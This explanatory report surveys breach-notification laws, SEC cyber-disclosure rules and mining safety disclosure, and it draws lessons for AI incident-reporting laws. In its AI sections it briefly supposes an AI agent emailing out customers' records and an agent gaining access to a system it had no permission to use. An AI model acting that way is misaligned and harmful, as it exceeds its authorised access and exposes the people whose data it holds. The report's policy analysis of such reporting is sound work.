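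Reporting differs between the two areas largely because of who holds the evidence. A robotaxi company owns the car, stores its sensor data and hears from the passenger, so it rarely has trouble detecting a crash or linking it to its software. With a medical device, the hospital sees the patient and the manufacturer understands the algorithm, but often neither has the other's information. Level 2 cars fall somewhere in between.

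Collecting reports from more groups of people could help where the evidence is scattered. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped to find some. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend compulsory reports for narrowly defined severe events and voluntary ones for the rest, because broad or vague duties can leave an agency with too many poor reports. NHTSA's decision to stop requiring reports of minor bumps is consistent with this advice. The approach suits AI medical devices less well, because someone first has to recognise that a severe event involved the algorithm.

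Some of the remaining gaps would be easy to close, because robotaxi companies already know their mileage, and device manufacturers know which products use AI and which version of the software was running. Finding errors that nobody notices would be harder. Hospitals would have to compare the software's output with what doctors later found, including in patients for whom nothing seemed to have gone wrong.

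## How many data breaches notification laws brought to light

Until 2003, a US company that exposed its customers' personal data could usually keep quiet about it. That year, California's breach-notification law began requiring companies to tell the people affected. All fifty states had such a law by 2018, according to Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* Federal rules added disclosure duties for health data, critical infrastructure and listed companies. The European Union had required notices only from telecoms companies until May 2018, when it extended the duty to almost every organisation. Australia's national scheme began the same year.

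Because the US states wrote their laws separately, researchers can compare places with different rules and estimate which provisions bring more breaches to light.

### Who must be told, and when

*Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) catalogued state breach notification laws when 47 states had one. The table lists its counts alongside the EU's rules.

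| Design choice | US states in 2017 | EU from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears about it | Affected customers in every state with a law; also the attorney general in 22 states, and credit reporting agencies in 31 if the breach is large enough | The national data protection authority, and in serious cases the people affected |
| Threshold of harm | 39 states let a company skip the notice if it finds no reasonable likelihood of harm | Companies must tell people if the breach is likely to put them at high risk |
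| Deadline | 7 states set a number of days, usually 30 or 45 | 72 hours to tell the authority; no fixed number of days to tell people |
| Publication | 7 attorneys general publish the notices | Authorities did not publish notices when the rules were adopted |

The harm threshold matters a lot because the company that had the breach decides whether it was met. Suppose a clerk emails a payroll file to the wrong supplier, who promises to delete it. In most states the employer could investigate, decide that harm was unlikely and tell nobody. Thirty states also exempted encrypted data.

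In 15 of the 22 states where companies had to notify the attorney general, the public couldn't see the notices.

### New reports or new breaches

The number of recorded data breaches, like the number of recorded AI incidents, can rise because more occur or because more are reported. Comparing the count before and after a notification law takes effect helps to separate the two, since hackers and careless employees have no reason to change their behavior on that date. If the count jumps in the first few months, most of the increase is probably breaches that companies would not have disclosed before the law.

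Suppose a regulator receives 10 voluntary notices a month before a law requires them and 60 a month soon after. Unless breaches suddenly became much more common, companies had been reporting about one in six of the breaches they report under the law. If the figure reaches 120 a month five years later, that doubling is much harder to interpret, because hacking, the amount of stored data and compliance with the law could all have grown in the meantime.

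Even an early jump in reports can mislead, because companies may clear a backlog of old breaches, or report trivial ones until they learn what the regulator wants. Delays also spread the jump over several months. In notices from four states in 2014, Bisogni and colleagues found that companies told customers an average of 44 days after discovering a breach and 102 days after it happened. Larger breaches take longer to surface, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*, which describes research using attorney-general records from eight states. The latest months in a breach archive therefore tend to show too few breaches, and the missing ones may be the largest.

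Changes in reporting also make long-run trends hard to interpret. Bisogni and colleagues cite work by Edwards and others that found no increase in the size or frequency of US breaches over about a decade. If notification laws were bringing a growing share of breaches into the record during those years, a flat count would mean that the true number was falling.

The choice of archive can also affect the count more than a law does. For 2014, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse listed 330 breaches and the Identity Theft Resource Center listed 783, so switching from the first to the second would more than double the count with no change in breaches or notices. An archive that relies on notices also records few breaches before a law requires them to be disclosed, so comparisons between states are often more informative than comparisons over time.

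### Attacks that listed companies kept quiet

Under SEC guidance from 2011, listed companies had to disclose cyberattacks that materially damaged their business, but managers largely decided what counted as material. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examines how managers used that discretion. It covers 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015, drawn from two databases.

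In 143 cases (52%), the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. The researchers classified another 47 (17%) as withheld, meaning the company had known about the attack for at least two days and said nothing before an outsider revealed it. Companies treated the other 86 as immaterial. The US retailer Target suffered a breach affecting 40 million payment cards in November 2013 and confirmed it only after customers and card companies had revealed it.

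The researchers then compared how share prices moved after the news came out.

| | Three days | One month |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the attack | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Company withheld it and outsiders revealed it | −1.47% | −3.56% |

For a company worth $10 billion, the average monthly fall in value would be $72 million after a disclosed attack and $356 million after a withheld one. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies hide the more severe attacks. The companies' own damage estimates supported this conclusion, as did an index based on the type of data, number of records and source of the breach.

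They also inferred when managers choose to speak. A manager who stays silent doesn't avoid the cost entirely, because investors know that some silent companies are hiding something and mark their shares down a little. That markdown equals the probability investors give to a hidden attack (p) multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks (L). Disclosure makes sense only if the attack would cost less than the markdown. At the break-even loss, T, the two are equal:

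T = p × L, so p = T / L

The researchers used 3.56%, the average fall for withheld attacks, as L. They couldn't observe T directly, only the average loss among disclosed attacks, which was 0.72%. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and T, their average is half of T, so T is 1.44%:

p = 1.44 / 3.56 ≈ 0.40

In this model, managers disclose an attack only once investors already think there is at least a 40% chance that one has happened.

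The 40% is a rough estimate. The three-day price changes give 45%. Without the assumption that losses are evenly spread, the data support only a minimum of about 20%. If "withheld" means at least 14 days of silence, the average monthly fall after discovery is 4.83%, which would put the threshold at about 30%.

A bigger problem is that L comes only from attacks that outsiders eventually found. Amir and colleagues assume that these are typical of all the attacks companies withheld, but severe attacks are harder to hide because, for example, customers notice when stolen card numbers are used. The attacks that stayed secret were probably milder on average. If so, companies may hide attacks of every size and get caught mainly for the severe ones. Part of the price fall could also be investors punishing the company for concealing the attack. Both problems make L too high and therefore p too low,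 so suspicion may have to be even higher than 40% before managers disclose an attack.

The 40% also isn't the share of attacks that companies hide, because attacks that nobody ever revealed aren't in the sample. The 47 withheld cases are therefore a minimum. Listed companies disclosed about 300 attacks in those six years, while Verizon put the number of breaches in the US private sector at more than 20,000. These two figures aren't directly comparable, since most private-sector businesses aren't listed and many of those breaches were presumably minor.

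Companies that stay silent usually say the attack was immaterial. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that the real reason is litigation, which follows disclosure almost automatically. McGregor gives the same reason for AI companies' reluctance to share incidents. But the threat of lawsuits also seems to encourage disclosure. High-tech companies, which the researchers treat as having a high litigation risk, were more likely to disclose, perhaps because they would lose more if caught. Companies that withheld attacks also had weaker governance and fewer financial analysts following them, so they had less reason to expect discovery.

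### The SEC's four-day rule

In July 2023 the SEC replaced some of this discretion with a deadline. Since 18 December 2023, a listed company has had four business days to report a material cyberattack under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events. It must describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its likely impact. The four days start when the company decides the attack is material. The company still makes that decision, but the SEC doesn't let it wait until an investigation ends. Companies can report other attacks voluntarily under Item 8.01.

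Debevoise, a law firm that tracks the filings, counted 26 companies that had filed under Item 1.05 by February 2025 (*Key Takeaways from a Year of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K*, 2025). By 21 May 2026 the firm's count had reached 29, and 50 companies had used the voluntary item, including five that had used both, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Counting those five once, 74 companies filed in 29 months, or about 31 a year.

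Listed companies disclosed roughly 50 attacks a year between 2010 and 2015, before the rule existed. The comparison is loose, because the older figure counts attacks rather than companies and includes disclosures made outside Form 8-K. Still, the figures show no sign of the large jump one would expect if the rule had ended widespread non-reporting. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found far fewer filings in the first year than the growth in cyberattacks would suggest.

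Even 29 is too high a count of the attacks that did serious financial damage. Debevoise describes a flurry of Item 1.05 filings in early 2024 in which companies said the attack had no material impact on their finances or results. They seem to have filed as a precaution. In May 2024 SEC staff clarified that Item 1.05 was for material incidents, and companies moved to the voluntary item. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that filed from April 2024 onwards, 26 voluntarily and 15 under Item 1.05.

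If Debevoise counted the same way throughout, only three more companies used Item 1.05 in the 15 months to May 2026. The initial surge in filings revealed incidents that companies might otherwise have kept quiet, but it happened because companies were unsure about the rule, and it faded once SEC staff clarified it.

This is a discouraging precedent for the proposal by Strauss and colleagues to extend the 8-K model to AI incidents. Such a rule might produce only a few dozen reports a year, mostly about events that cost the company money.

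Five banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05, which requires public companies to disclose material cyber incidents, according to LexBlog. Freewritings.law reports that in April 2026 five trade groups asked the SEC to rescind or significantly narrow both Item 1.05 and the annual disclosure of how companies manage cyber risk. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for matching changes to the forms that foreign companies use.

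Item 1.05 was still in use in June 2026, when River Financial Corp filed under it, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*. The SEC planned to propose broader changes to company disclosure in October, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* named cybersecurity as a possible topic. A separate proposal in November, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would not change the annual cyber disclosure.

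### What stricter state laws would have revealed

Bisogni and colleagues picture breaches as an iceberg with four layers. The top layer is breaches that the public knows about. The second is breaches that companies told customers or officials about but that never became public. The third is breaches that companies detected and told nobody about, and the fourth is breaches that nobody detected. The researchers used differences between state laws to estimate the second layer and part of the third.

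They took 1,502 breaches from the Identity Theft Resource Center's list for 2014 and 2015, and sorted them by state and by five sectors. They then fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than pure chance would allow. In effect, the model is:

reported breaches = number of firms × sector's base rate × effect of each legal provision

The effects multiply when a state has several of these provisions. In a state with 100,000 firms in "retail and other business", the sector with the lowest rate, those firms would have about 4.7 publicly reported breaches a year if the state had none of the provisions in the model. If the law let companies skip notices when they judged harm unlikely, the number would drop to 3.7. If the state instead had no such exemption, required companies to inform credit agencies, and had an attorney general who published the notices,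 the number would rise to 9.0.

The model predicted that 1,264 breaches would have been publicly reported in 2015 if every state had used the strict version, compared with 781 on the actual list. Patchy laws therefore kept about 480 breaches from the public, and the list held about 62% of what uniformly strict laws would have revealed. Most of the increase came from the rules on informing credit agencies and publishing notices. With those two rules alone, and the harm exemption available in every state, the total would have been 1,005.

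This estimate depends on the assumption that firms in the same sector are equally likely to suffer a breach in every state, so that the remaining differences come from the laws. The researchers checked whether crime rates, household income or the concentration of firms could explain the differences instead, and found no decisive effect. A harder problem is that the list assigns each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters, but a company's legal duties depend on where its customers live. A Texas retailer with Californian customers has to follow California's law too, and might send the same notice to everyone. This would reduce the differences between states and probably make the laws look less effective than they are.

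The 1,264 also leaves out breaches that companies illegally hid and breaches that nobody detected. Bisogni and colleagues have only indirect evidence about the undetected ones. Reported breaches per firm were about 4 times as common in finance as in retail and other business, 9 times as common in medicine and 12 times as common in education. The retail group's notices also included only 29 accidental disclosures, where the overall pattern would predict 51. Shops surely send files to the wrong person too, so many of these mistakes probably go unnoticed or unreported. But a typical shop holds less sensitive data than a hospital, and federal law already covers breaches in medicine and finance, so the ratios can't be turned into a number of missing breaches.

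*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applied capture-recapture to attacks on Dutch businesses in which hackers lock up data and demand payment. Its three lists came from the police, companies that help victims recover, and the web pages where gangs leak stolen data. The leak pages are especially useful because they can name victims that told nobody. An earlier version of the paper (2025) estimated 138 attacks on large companies over the four years from 2019.

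### Which provisions raised reporting most

The state comparison gives an estimated effect for each provision, with the others held constant.

| Provision | Change in publicly reported breaches | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general receives and publishes notices | +43% | +7% to +93% |
| Companies must inform credit agencies | +34% | +11% to +61% |
| Customers can sue over a missing notice | +13% | −6% to +35% |
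| Attorney general receives notices but doesn't publish them | +5% | −14% to +28% |
| Law caps the penalty for failing to notify | −5% | −20% to +12% |
| Company can skip the notice if it judges harm unlikely | −21% | −35% to −3% |

Publishing breach notices had the largest effect on what the public learned, while sending them to an official who kept them private made little difference. Part of this effect is almost automatic, because the Identity Theft Resource Center collects the published letters. Publication probably showed existing notices to more people rather than making companies send more of them. That is still useful and takes little extra work, since an attorney general who already receives the letters only has to post them. Publication also brings smaller breaches to light. The median reported breach affected 6,000 records in states where the attorney general kept the letters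 private and credit agencies weren't informed, and far fewer in states that published them. Bisogni and Asghari (2020) also concluded in *More Than a Suspect* that publication helps the wider security community learn about breaches.

The result for credit agencies is harder to explain. Bisogni and colleagues suggest that the agencies alert other organisations, or that a second warning makes customers take the breach more seriously and contact the press. However, the duty to notify the agencies applies only to breaches affecting more than 1,000 to 10,000 people, depending on the state, so it can't directly explain extra reports of smaller breaches. States with this rule may also differ in ways the model misses.

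The harm exemption seems to matter mainly for ordinary businesses. When the researchers left out finance, retail and other business, to reduce the problem of companies operating in several states, the exemption's effect disappeared, with the estimate going from −21% to +2%. They write that the direction of the results didn't change, but the estimate for this provision did change sign. In another version of the model, which let the effects vary by sector, the exemption roughly halved reports from retail and other business but cut those from medicine by only about 7%. It fitted the data slightly less well, but the pattern makes sense because hospitals have to follow federal rules whatever their state allows.

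Penalties and the right to sue had no clear effect, though the ranges are too wide to rule out a moderate one. The researchers didn't test deadlines in this model. Their separate analysis of notices from four states found no sign that any legal provision made companies notify customers faster.

Vague thresholds are also linked to insider trading. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were more likely to trade on news of a cyberattack before disclosing it when reporting was left to their discretion than when state law clearly required it.

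All these effects concern breaches that become public. A regulator that keeps reports private can collect far more of them. Dutch organisations reported 2,300 breaches to their data protection authority in the first quarter of 2017, almost twice the 1,264 that Bisogni and colleagues predicted for the entire United States in a full year under strict laws. Per person, the Dutch rate was more than 100 times higher. The Dutch figure is for reports to an authority and the US figure is for breaches that became public, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

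Bisogni and colleagues think that organisations over-report to the authority out of caution, because a private report does little damage to their reputation. They recommend that European regulators publish these reports after a grace period. This would make many more breaches public, but some organisations might stop reporting doubtful cases, knowing that customers would eventually read about them.

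## What breach notification did to harm and to companies' conduct

A notification law can reduce harm in two ways. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or watch their accounts, and companies that want to avoid sending notices can protect their data better. Researchers have mostly tested this by checking whether identity theft fell. They can't use the number of recorded breaches, because the laws cause more breaches to be recorded.

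### Comparing states with and without a law

States adopted breach notification laws at different times, so researchers can compare the change in identity theft complaints in a state that has just adopted a law with the change over the same period in a state that hasn't, a method economists call difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made almost any law from those years look like a failure, because complaints nationwide rose from 54 per 100,000 people in 2002 to 99 in 2008.

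Kesari illustrates it with Colorado, which adopted a law in 2006, and New Mexico, which had none.

| Identity-theft reports per 100,000 people | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 92.5 | 89 | −3.5 |
| New Mexico | 83 | 87.5 | +4.5 |

If Colorado had followed New Mexico, its reports would have risen by 4.5 per 100,000. They fell by 3.5 instead, so the estimated effect of the law is 8 fewer reports per 100,000:

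−3.5 − 4.5 = −8

This comparison works only if the two states would have followed parallel trends without the law. Two years of data from two states can't establish that, so the actual studies use most or all of the fifty states over many years.

### A small fall in identity theft

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used data from 2002 to 2006 and found that the laws had no statistically significant effect on identity theft. They suggested that breaches might cause too small a share of identity theft for the laws to change the total noticeably, and that the data might be too poor to show an effect.

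They then extended the data to 2009, and a later draft of the paper estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 5.7%, with a 95% range of 1.7% to 9.8%. The 2011 journal version put the reduction at 6.1%, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters.

The extra years probably explain much of the change. By the end of 2006, 28 states had a law, but 27 of them had adopted it in 2005 or 2006, so the first version covered little time in which an effect could appear. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one. The researchers had also obtained monthly complaint figures through a freedom-of-information request and grouped them into half-years.

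The result depends somewhat on the method. The 5.7% comes from a model of percentage changes in the number of complaints. When the researchers modelled complaints per 100,000 people instead, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. They also checked whether states passed laws because identity theft was high, which could have made the comparison misleading, and found that states with high rates adopted laws no earlier or faster than others.

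The draft describes the 5.7% as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the model counts identity theft of every kind. Corporate breaches cause about 30% of the cases whose origin is known. If the law affects only those, and the same share holds for the rest, breach-related theft must have fallen by about a fifth to produce the published estimate:

6.1 / 30 ≈ 20%

That would be a large effect for letters that many people ignore. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring accepted it. In one survey, 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored breach notices. Either companies improved their security considerably, or the true effect is nearer the bottom of the range.

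Companies may have had only a modest incentive to improve. In early 2007, the retailer TJ Maxx disclosed a breach of more than 47 million customer records. It reported costs of $178 million from the breach, but a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

Bisogni and Asghari, using data from 2005 to 2017 and a different statistical method, also found that breach notification laws slightly reduce identity theft. States with more breaches also have more identity theft, but they found that this is mainly because large states have more of both. This correlation is therefore poor evidence that one causes the other.

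### Which provisions reduced harm

Kesari extended the data to 2020 and estimated the effect of each legal provision separately. He used synthetic controls, a development of difference-in-differences. The method compares Massachusetts, for example, with a weighted average of states without the provision, rather than with one neighbour. The weights are chosen so that the average matches Massachusetts's identity-theft figures before the law changed, and the method then measures how far the two diverge afterwards.

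| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must disclose the loss of encrypted data if the key was stolen too | −11.5% |
| Companies must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Law sets a time limit for notifying customers | −9.3% |
| Companies must notify credit agencies | −7.7% |
| Basic duty to notify customers | −5.6% |
| Customers can sue | −3.4% |
| Companies must disclose even breaches they judge low-risk | +4.9% |

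Kesari's summary gives no margins of error for these figures, and results varied a lot between states. Reports rose in Texas and Florida after they passed their basic laws, and Kesari concludes that little evidence shows the basic duty made a difference. The percentages also shouldn't be added together, because a state may adopt several provisions at once, and Kesari's model adjusts for factors such as age and internet access but not for the state's other provisions.

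The provisions that reduced harm aren't always the ones that made more breaches public. Bisogni and colleagues found that notifying an attorney general who kept the letters private added little to the public record. Kesari groups attorneys general who publish the letters with those who don't, so he can't say whether private notification alone reduces harm. It plausibly does, since a regulator can investigate a company or recover money for its customers without publishing anything.

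The same split is sharper for the low-risk exemption. In the earlier study, the exemption reduced publicly reported breaches by about a fifth, but in Kesari's, states without it had about 5% more identity-theft reports. He suggests that companies invest in security to qualify for the exemption, and that the investigation required to claim it may improve their practices. The extra notices in states without the exemption may also have prompted more victims to complain. Kesari doubts this, but he can't rule it out because his data consist of complaints.

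Other researchers disagree with him about the details. Kesari reports that Sullivan and Maniff, who used ordinary regression on data up to 2015, found that time limits and encryption rules increased identity theft. Greenwood and Vaaler found that the laws had no effect on either breaches or identity theft. Most estimates of the basic laws' effect are either zero or a fall of about 6%, so a small reduction seems likely. How the individual provisions rank is much less certain.

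### Complaints as a measure of harm

Romanosky and colleagues and Kesari both measured identity theft by the complaints that reach the FTC, and most victims never complain. The FTC's files contained 247,747 reports for 2005, while Javelin Research estimated that there were 8.9 million victims that year:

247,747 / 8,900,000 ≈ 2.8%

Under-reporting doesn't bias the comparison between states if the share of victims who complain stays the same or changes equally everywhere. But the effects at issue are so small that a slight change in reporting could hide them. If a law reduced identity theft by 6% and its notices raised the share of victims who complain from 2.8% to 3.0%, the number of complaints would hardly change and the law would seem to have failed.

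Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting how often two newspapers in each state mentioned identity theft, as a measure of public awareness, and their result held. Newspaper mentions are a rough proxy, though, because people can also learn about identity theft from the breach notice itself. Kesari adds that agencies in only about half the states send their complaints directly to the FTC's database, so the database probably captures more of the identity theft in those states.

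### Fewer written findings

Notification laws require companies to announce a breach but usually require few details about why it happened. In the US, lawyers often control the investigation into the cause. They hire the forensic firm on the company's behalf so that they can claim its findings are confidential under *attorney-client privilege*, which protects communications made to obtain legal advice, or *work-product immunity*, which protects material prepared because a lawsuit is likely.

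*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022. The three researchers and a colleague used the same interviews in *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), which lists the interviewees as 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others. The researchers asked 23 of the lawyers more detailed questions, and sent participants a summary of the findings to check.

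None of those 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Lawyers who allowed a report often edited it. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

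Several lawyers were more willing to commission a written report if the company had been breached despite good security, and less willing if its security was very poor or a lawsuit was likely. The reports that exist therefore give too favourable a picture of companies' security and contain the least information about the worst failures.

Lawyers also avoid written recommendations. If a report lists nine improvements and the company makes three, a plaintiff in a later lawsuit can point to the other six. Many lawyers thought telling the client in person was enough. The investigators disagreed, because technical staff change jobs and because a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block is impractical to read aloud.

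Courts have recently made these documents harder to keep secret, but the result seems to be fewer documents rather than more disclosure. Many of the lawyers had lost confidence in privilege after rulings against the bank Capital One and the convenience-store chain Rutter's. One said that about 75% of his investigations used to produce a written report, and that at most 25% now do. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* (2025) describes further rulings that weaken privilege.

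Regulators often don't see the findings either. Woods and colleagues found that lawyers typically advise companies not to share them in writing with regulators or insurers. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, guidance from another law firm, also warns that sharing material with regulators weakens the claim to privilege.

The researchers acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are across all breaches. They chose many of their subjects from firms that insurers recommend, and lawyers who depend on insurers for work were the most likely to avoid reports. But the recommended firms handle a lot of breaches. One law firm, Mullen Coughlin, was on the approved lists of 20 of the 24 insurers the researchers checked in 2022.

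Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the investigation, whether or not a lawyer runs it, and in return requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence. This seems better than abolishing privilege, because a company can decline to write a report but can't easily avoid a direct question about how the attacker got in. The proposal would still depend on companies answering honestly, and a plaintiff could use the answers.

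### Longer warnings that say less

Disclosure rules can also lead companies to publish uninformative text. The SEC's 2011 guidance to listed companies covered cyber risks as well as past attacks. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, compared companies' annual reports with the incidents those companies later suffered. Before the guidance, companies that warned of cyber risk were more likely to report an incident later. After it, there was no significant relationship between warnings and later reported incidents.

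The likely reason is that companies began to include a warning regardless of their level of risk, so investors could no longer use its presence to tell companies apart. Longer warnings were still associated with more incidents, so the guidance didn't make the warnings useless. On balance, the researchers support the SEC's emphasis on disclosure.

In *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, Adams and Moore (2025) studied 61 listed companies that suffered a ransomware attack between 2018 and 2021. They sorted 7,681 statements from the companies' annual reports by subject.

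| In the annual report for | Companies that discuss possible cyber risks | Companies that discuss damage from an incident | Companies that discuss their response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year before the attack | 98% | 35% | 3% |
| The year of the attack | 98% | 87% | 55% |

Most companies acknowledged damage, but a quarter never used the word "ransomware" in any of the annual reports studied, and only about half explained what they had done about the attack. The typical number of cyber-related statements roughly doubled after an attack, but much of the text still concerned what might happen in the future.

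Companies wrote more about their precautions when the SEC specifically required it. From December 2023, their annual reports had to include a separate section on how they manage cyber risk. Among the 38 companies that had filed one, the median number of statements about precautions was 1 without the new section and 19 with it. Adams and Moore haven't yet analysed what those statements contain, so they may be informative or just more boilerplate.

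Companies also gave little detail under the SEC's rule on reporting individual attacks. They described a material impact for fewer than 10% of the incidents they disclosed in the rule's first year, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025). BreachRx, which sells incident-management software, found that 52% of 71 filings contained only boilerplate about the filing company's response, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

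### Mines that had to tell their investors

The mining study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite is the best evidence that publication changes conduct. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. According to State of the Planet, Congress added the rule after an explosion at a mine that inspectors had cited for more than 600 violations in the previous 18 months. The records were already public elsewhere, so the rule changed only who was likely to see them.

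Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners didn't. The sample included 151 SEC-registered owners, according to Woody in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. At the mines covered by the rule, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, but productivity also fell.

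Companies could have reduced the injury figure by recording fewer injuries, but inspectors issue the citations, so the fall in both makes it more likely that the mines became safer. The two groups of mines may still have differed in other ways. For example, the explosion may have drawn more public attention to large listed companies.

Investors seem to have paid attention. Companies must also file a current report when an inspector finds an imminent danger, and their value fell by an average of 0.39% when they did, according to an earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*

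Kesari, by contrast, thinks damage to a company's reputation does little to improve data security. The two results are compatible because the disclosures differ. Mine owners report the same measures every quarter, inspectors check some of them, and investors can compare companies. A breach notice is usually a single letter that the company words itself.

### What carries over to AI

A data breach is usually a recognisable event, and the company can work out whose records it exposed. Many AI harms lack one or both of these features.

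| AI failure | Is there a clear event? | Does the company know whom to tell? | What could they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent emails out customers' records | Yes | Yes | Protect their accounts, as after any breach |
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Yes, if someone finds the conversation | Usually only the account holder | Seek help, if it isn't too late |
| A credit model penalises certain postcodes | No | It knows whom the model scored, but not who lost out | Ask for a new decision |
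| A scammer clones a relative's voice | Yes, to the victim | The developer usually doesn't | Little, once the money is gone |

Existing notification laws cover most cases in which an AI agent leaks records, because such a leak is close enough to an ordinary breach. Letters to individuals would achieve less for other kinds of AI failure. The credit model is a partial exception, because the lender has a list of everyone it scored. If somebody found the fault, the lender could tell everyone on the list that the model was faulty without knowing which applicants it had wrongly refused.

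Reporting to a regulator doesn't require the company to identify victims, so it suits a wider range of AI failures. But Kesari's figure of about 10% doesn't measure how much harm such reporting would prevent. Part of the benefit of breach notification may come from victims freezing their credit or recovering money, which wouldn't help someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot.

Exemptions for events judged unlikely to cause harm look riskier for AI than for data breaches. A company that loses a laptop can check whether the data on it was encrypted, but a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice usually can't see what the user did next. Its judgement that harm was unlikely would be closer to a guess. A duty to report could instead depend on facts the company can observe, such as an agent gaining access to a system it had no permission to use.

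The findings about lawyers apply to AI almost unchanged, because they concern lawsuits rather than the kind of failure, and AI companies have the same fear of being sued. If a rule required only "a report", companies would probably submit a carefully edited one. A rule that required them to state which version of the model was running, what it did and when staff first noticed would be harder to satisfy with generic text. AI developers' transcripts also give investigators more evidence than they have after many breaches.

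Detection is a bigger problem. Romanosky and colleagues noted in 2008 that a high cost of disclosure could discourage companies from installing tools that find breaches. An undetected breach may still come to light when a thief uses the data, but bias in a model may never be noticed. For such harms, a duty to disclose known failures could make matters worse unless the law also requires companies to look for them.

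Disclosure in mining is a model for AI failures that outsiders can count, such as robotaxi crashes. If companies published their crashes and mileage in a standard form each quarter, investors and customers could compare them, and police or insurance records could expose some omissions. No comparable records exist for discrimination or bad advice, so someone would first have to test the systems independently.

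The breach studies also show that judging an AI reporting law by its effect on harm requires measuring harm separately from the number of reports, because the two can move in opposite directions. Romanosky and colleagues cite work by Epple and Visscher on oil transfers, in which a 10% increase in coast guard monitoring reduced the volume spilled by 3.1% but raised the number of recorded spills by 2.1%, because inspectors detected more of them.

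Researchers could see the fall in volume only because the FTC measured it separately, by collecting identity-theft complaints from a few years before the first notification law. Even so, Kesari had to leave out California's 2003 law because he had too few earlier years to compare it with. AI has no similar record of harm. Without several years of data from before a reporting law takes effect, researchers will struggle to tell whether the law prevented any harm.

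## What the AI incident-reporting laws would capture

Since 2024 the European Union and three US states have passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious failures to a government office. Unlike breach-notification laws, these don't require companies to tell the people they harm, and the public will see yearly summaries at most. The thresholds are so high that few AI incidents already on record would require a report.

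### Who must report what

| Law and start date | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (originally August 2026) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | The national authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (August 2025) | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
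| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois's SB 315 (January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | Anonymised yearly summary by 2029 |

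High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include software for hiring, credit scoring and police face recognition. The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

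Under Article 73, a provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, according to *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for companies. The first report can be incomplete. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives August 2026 as the original start date, but the Commission later proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

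Article 55's only deadline is "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives signatories, which include OpenAI, five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

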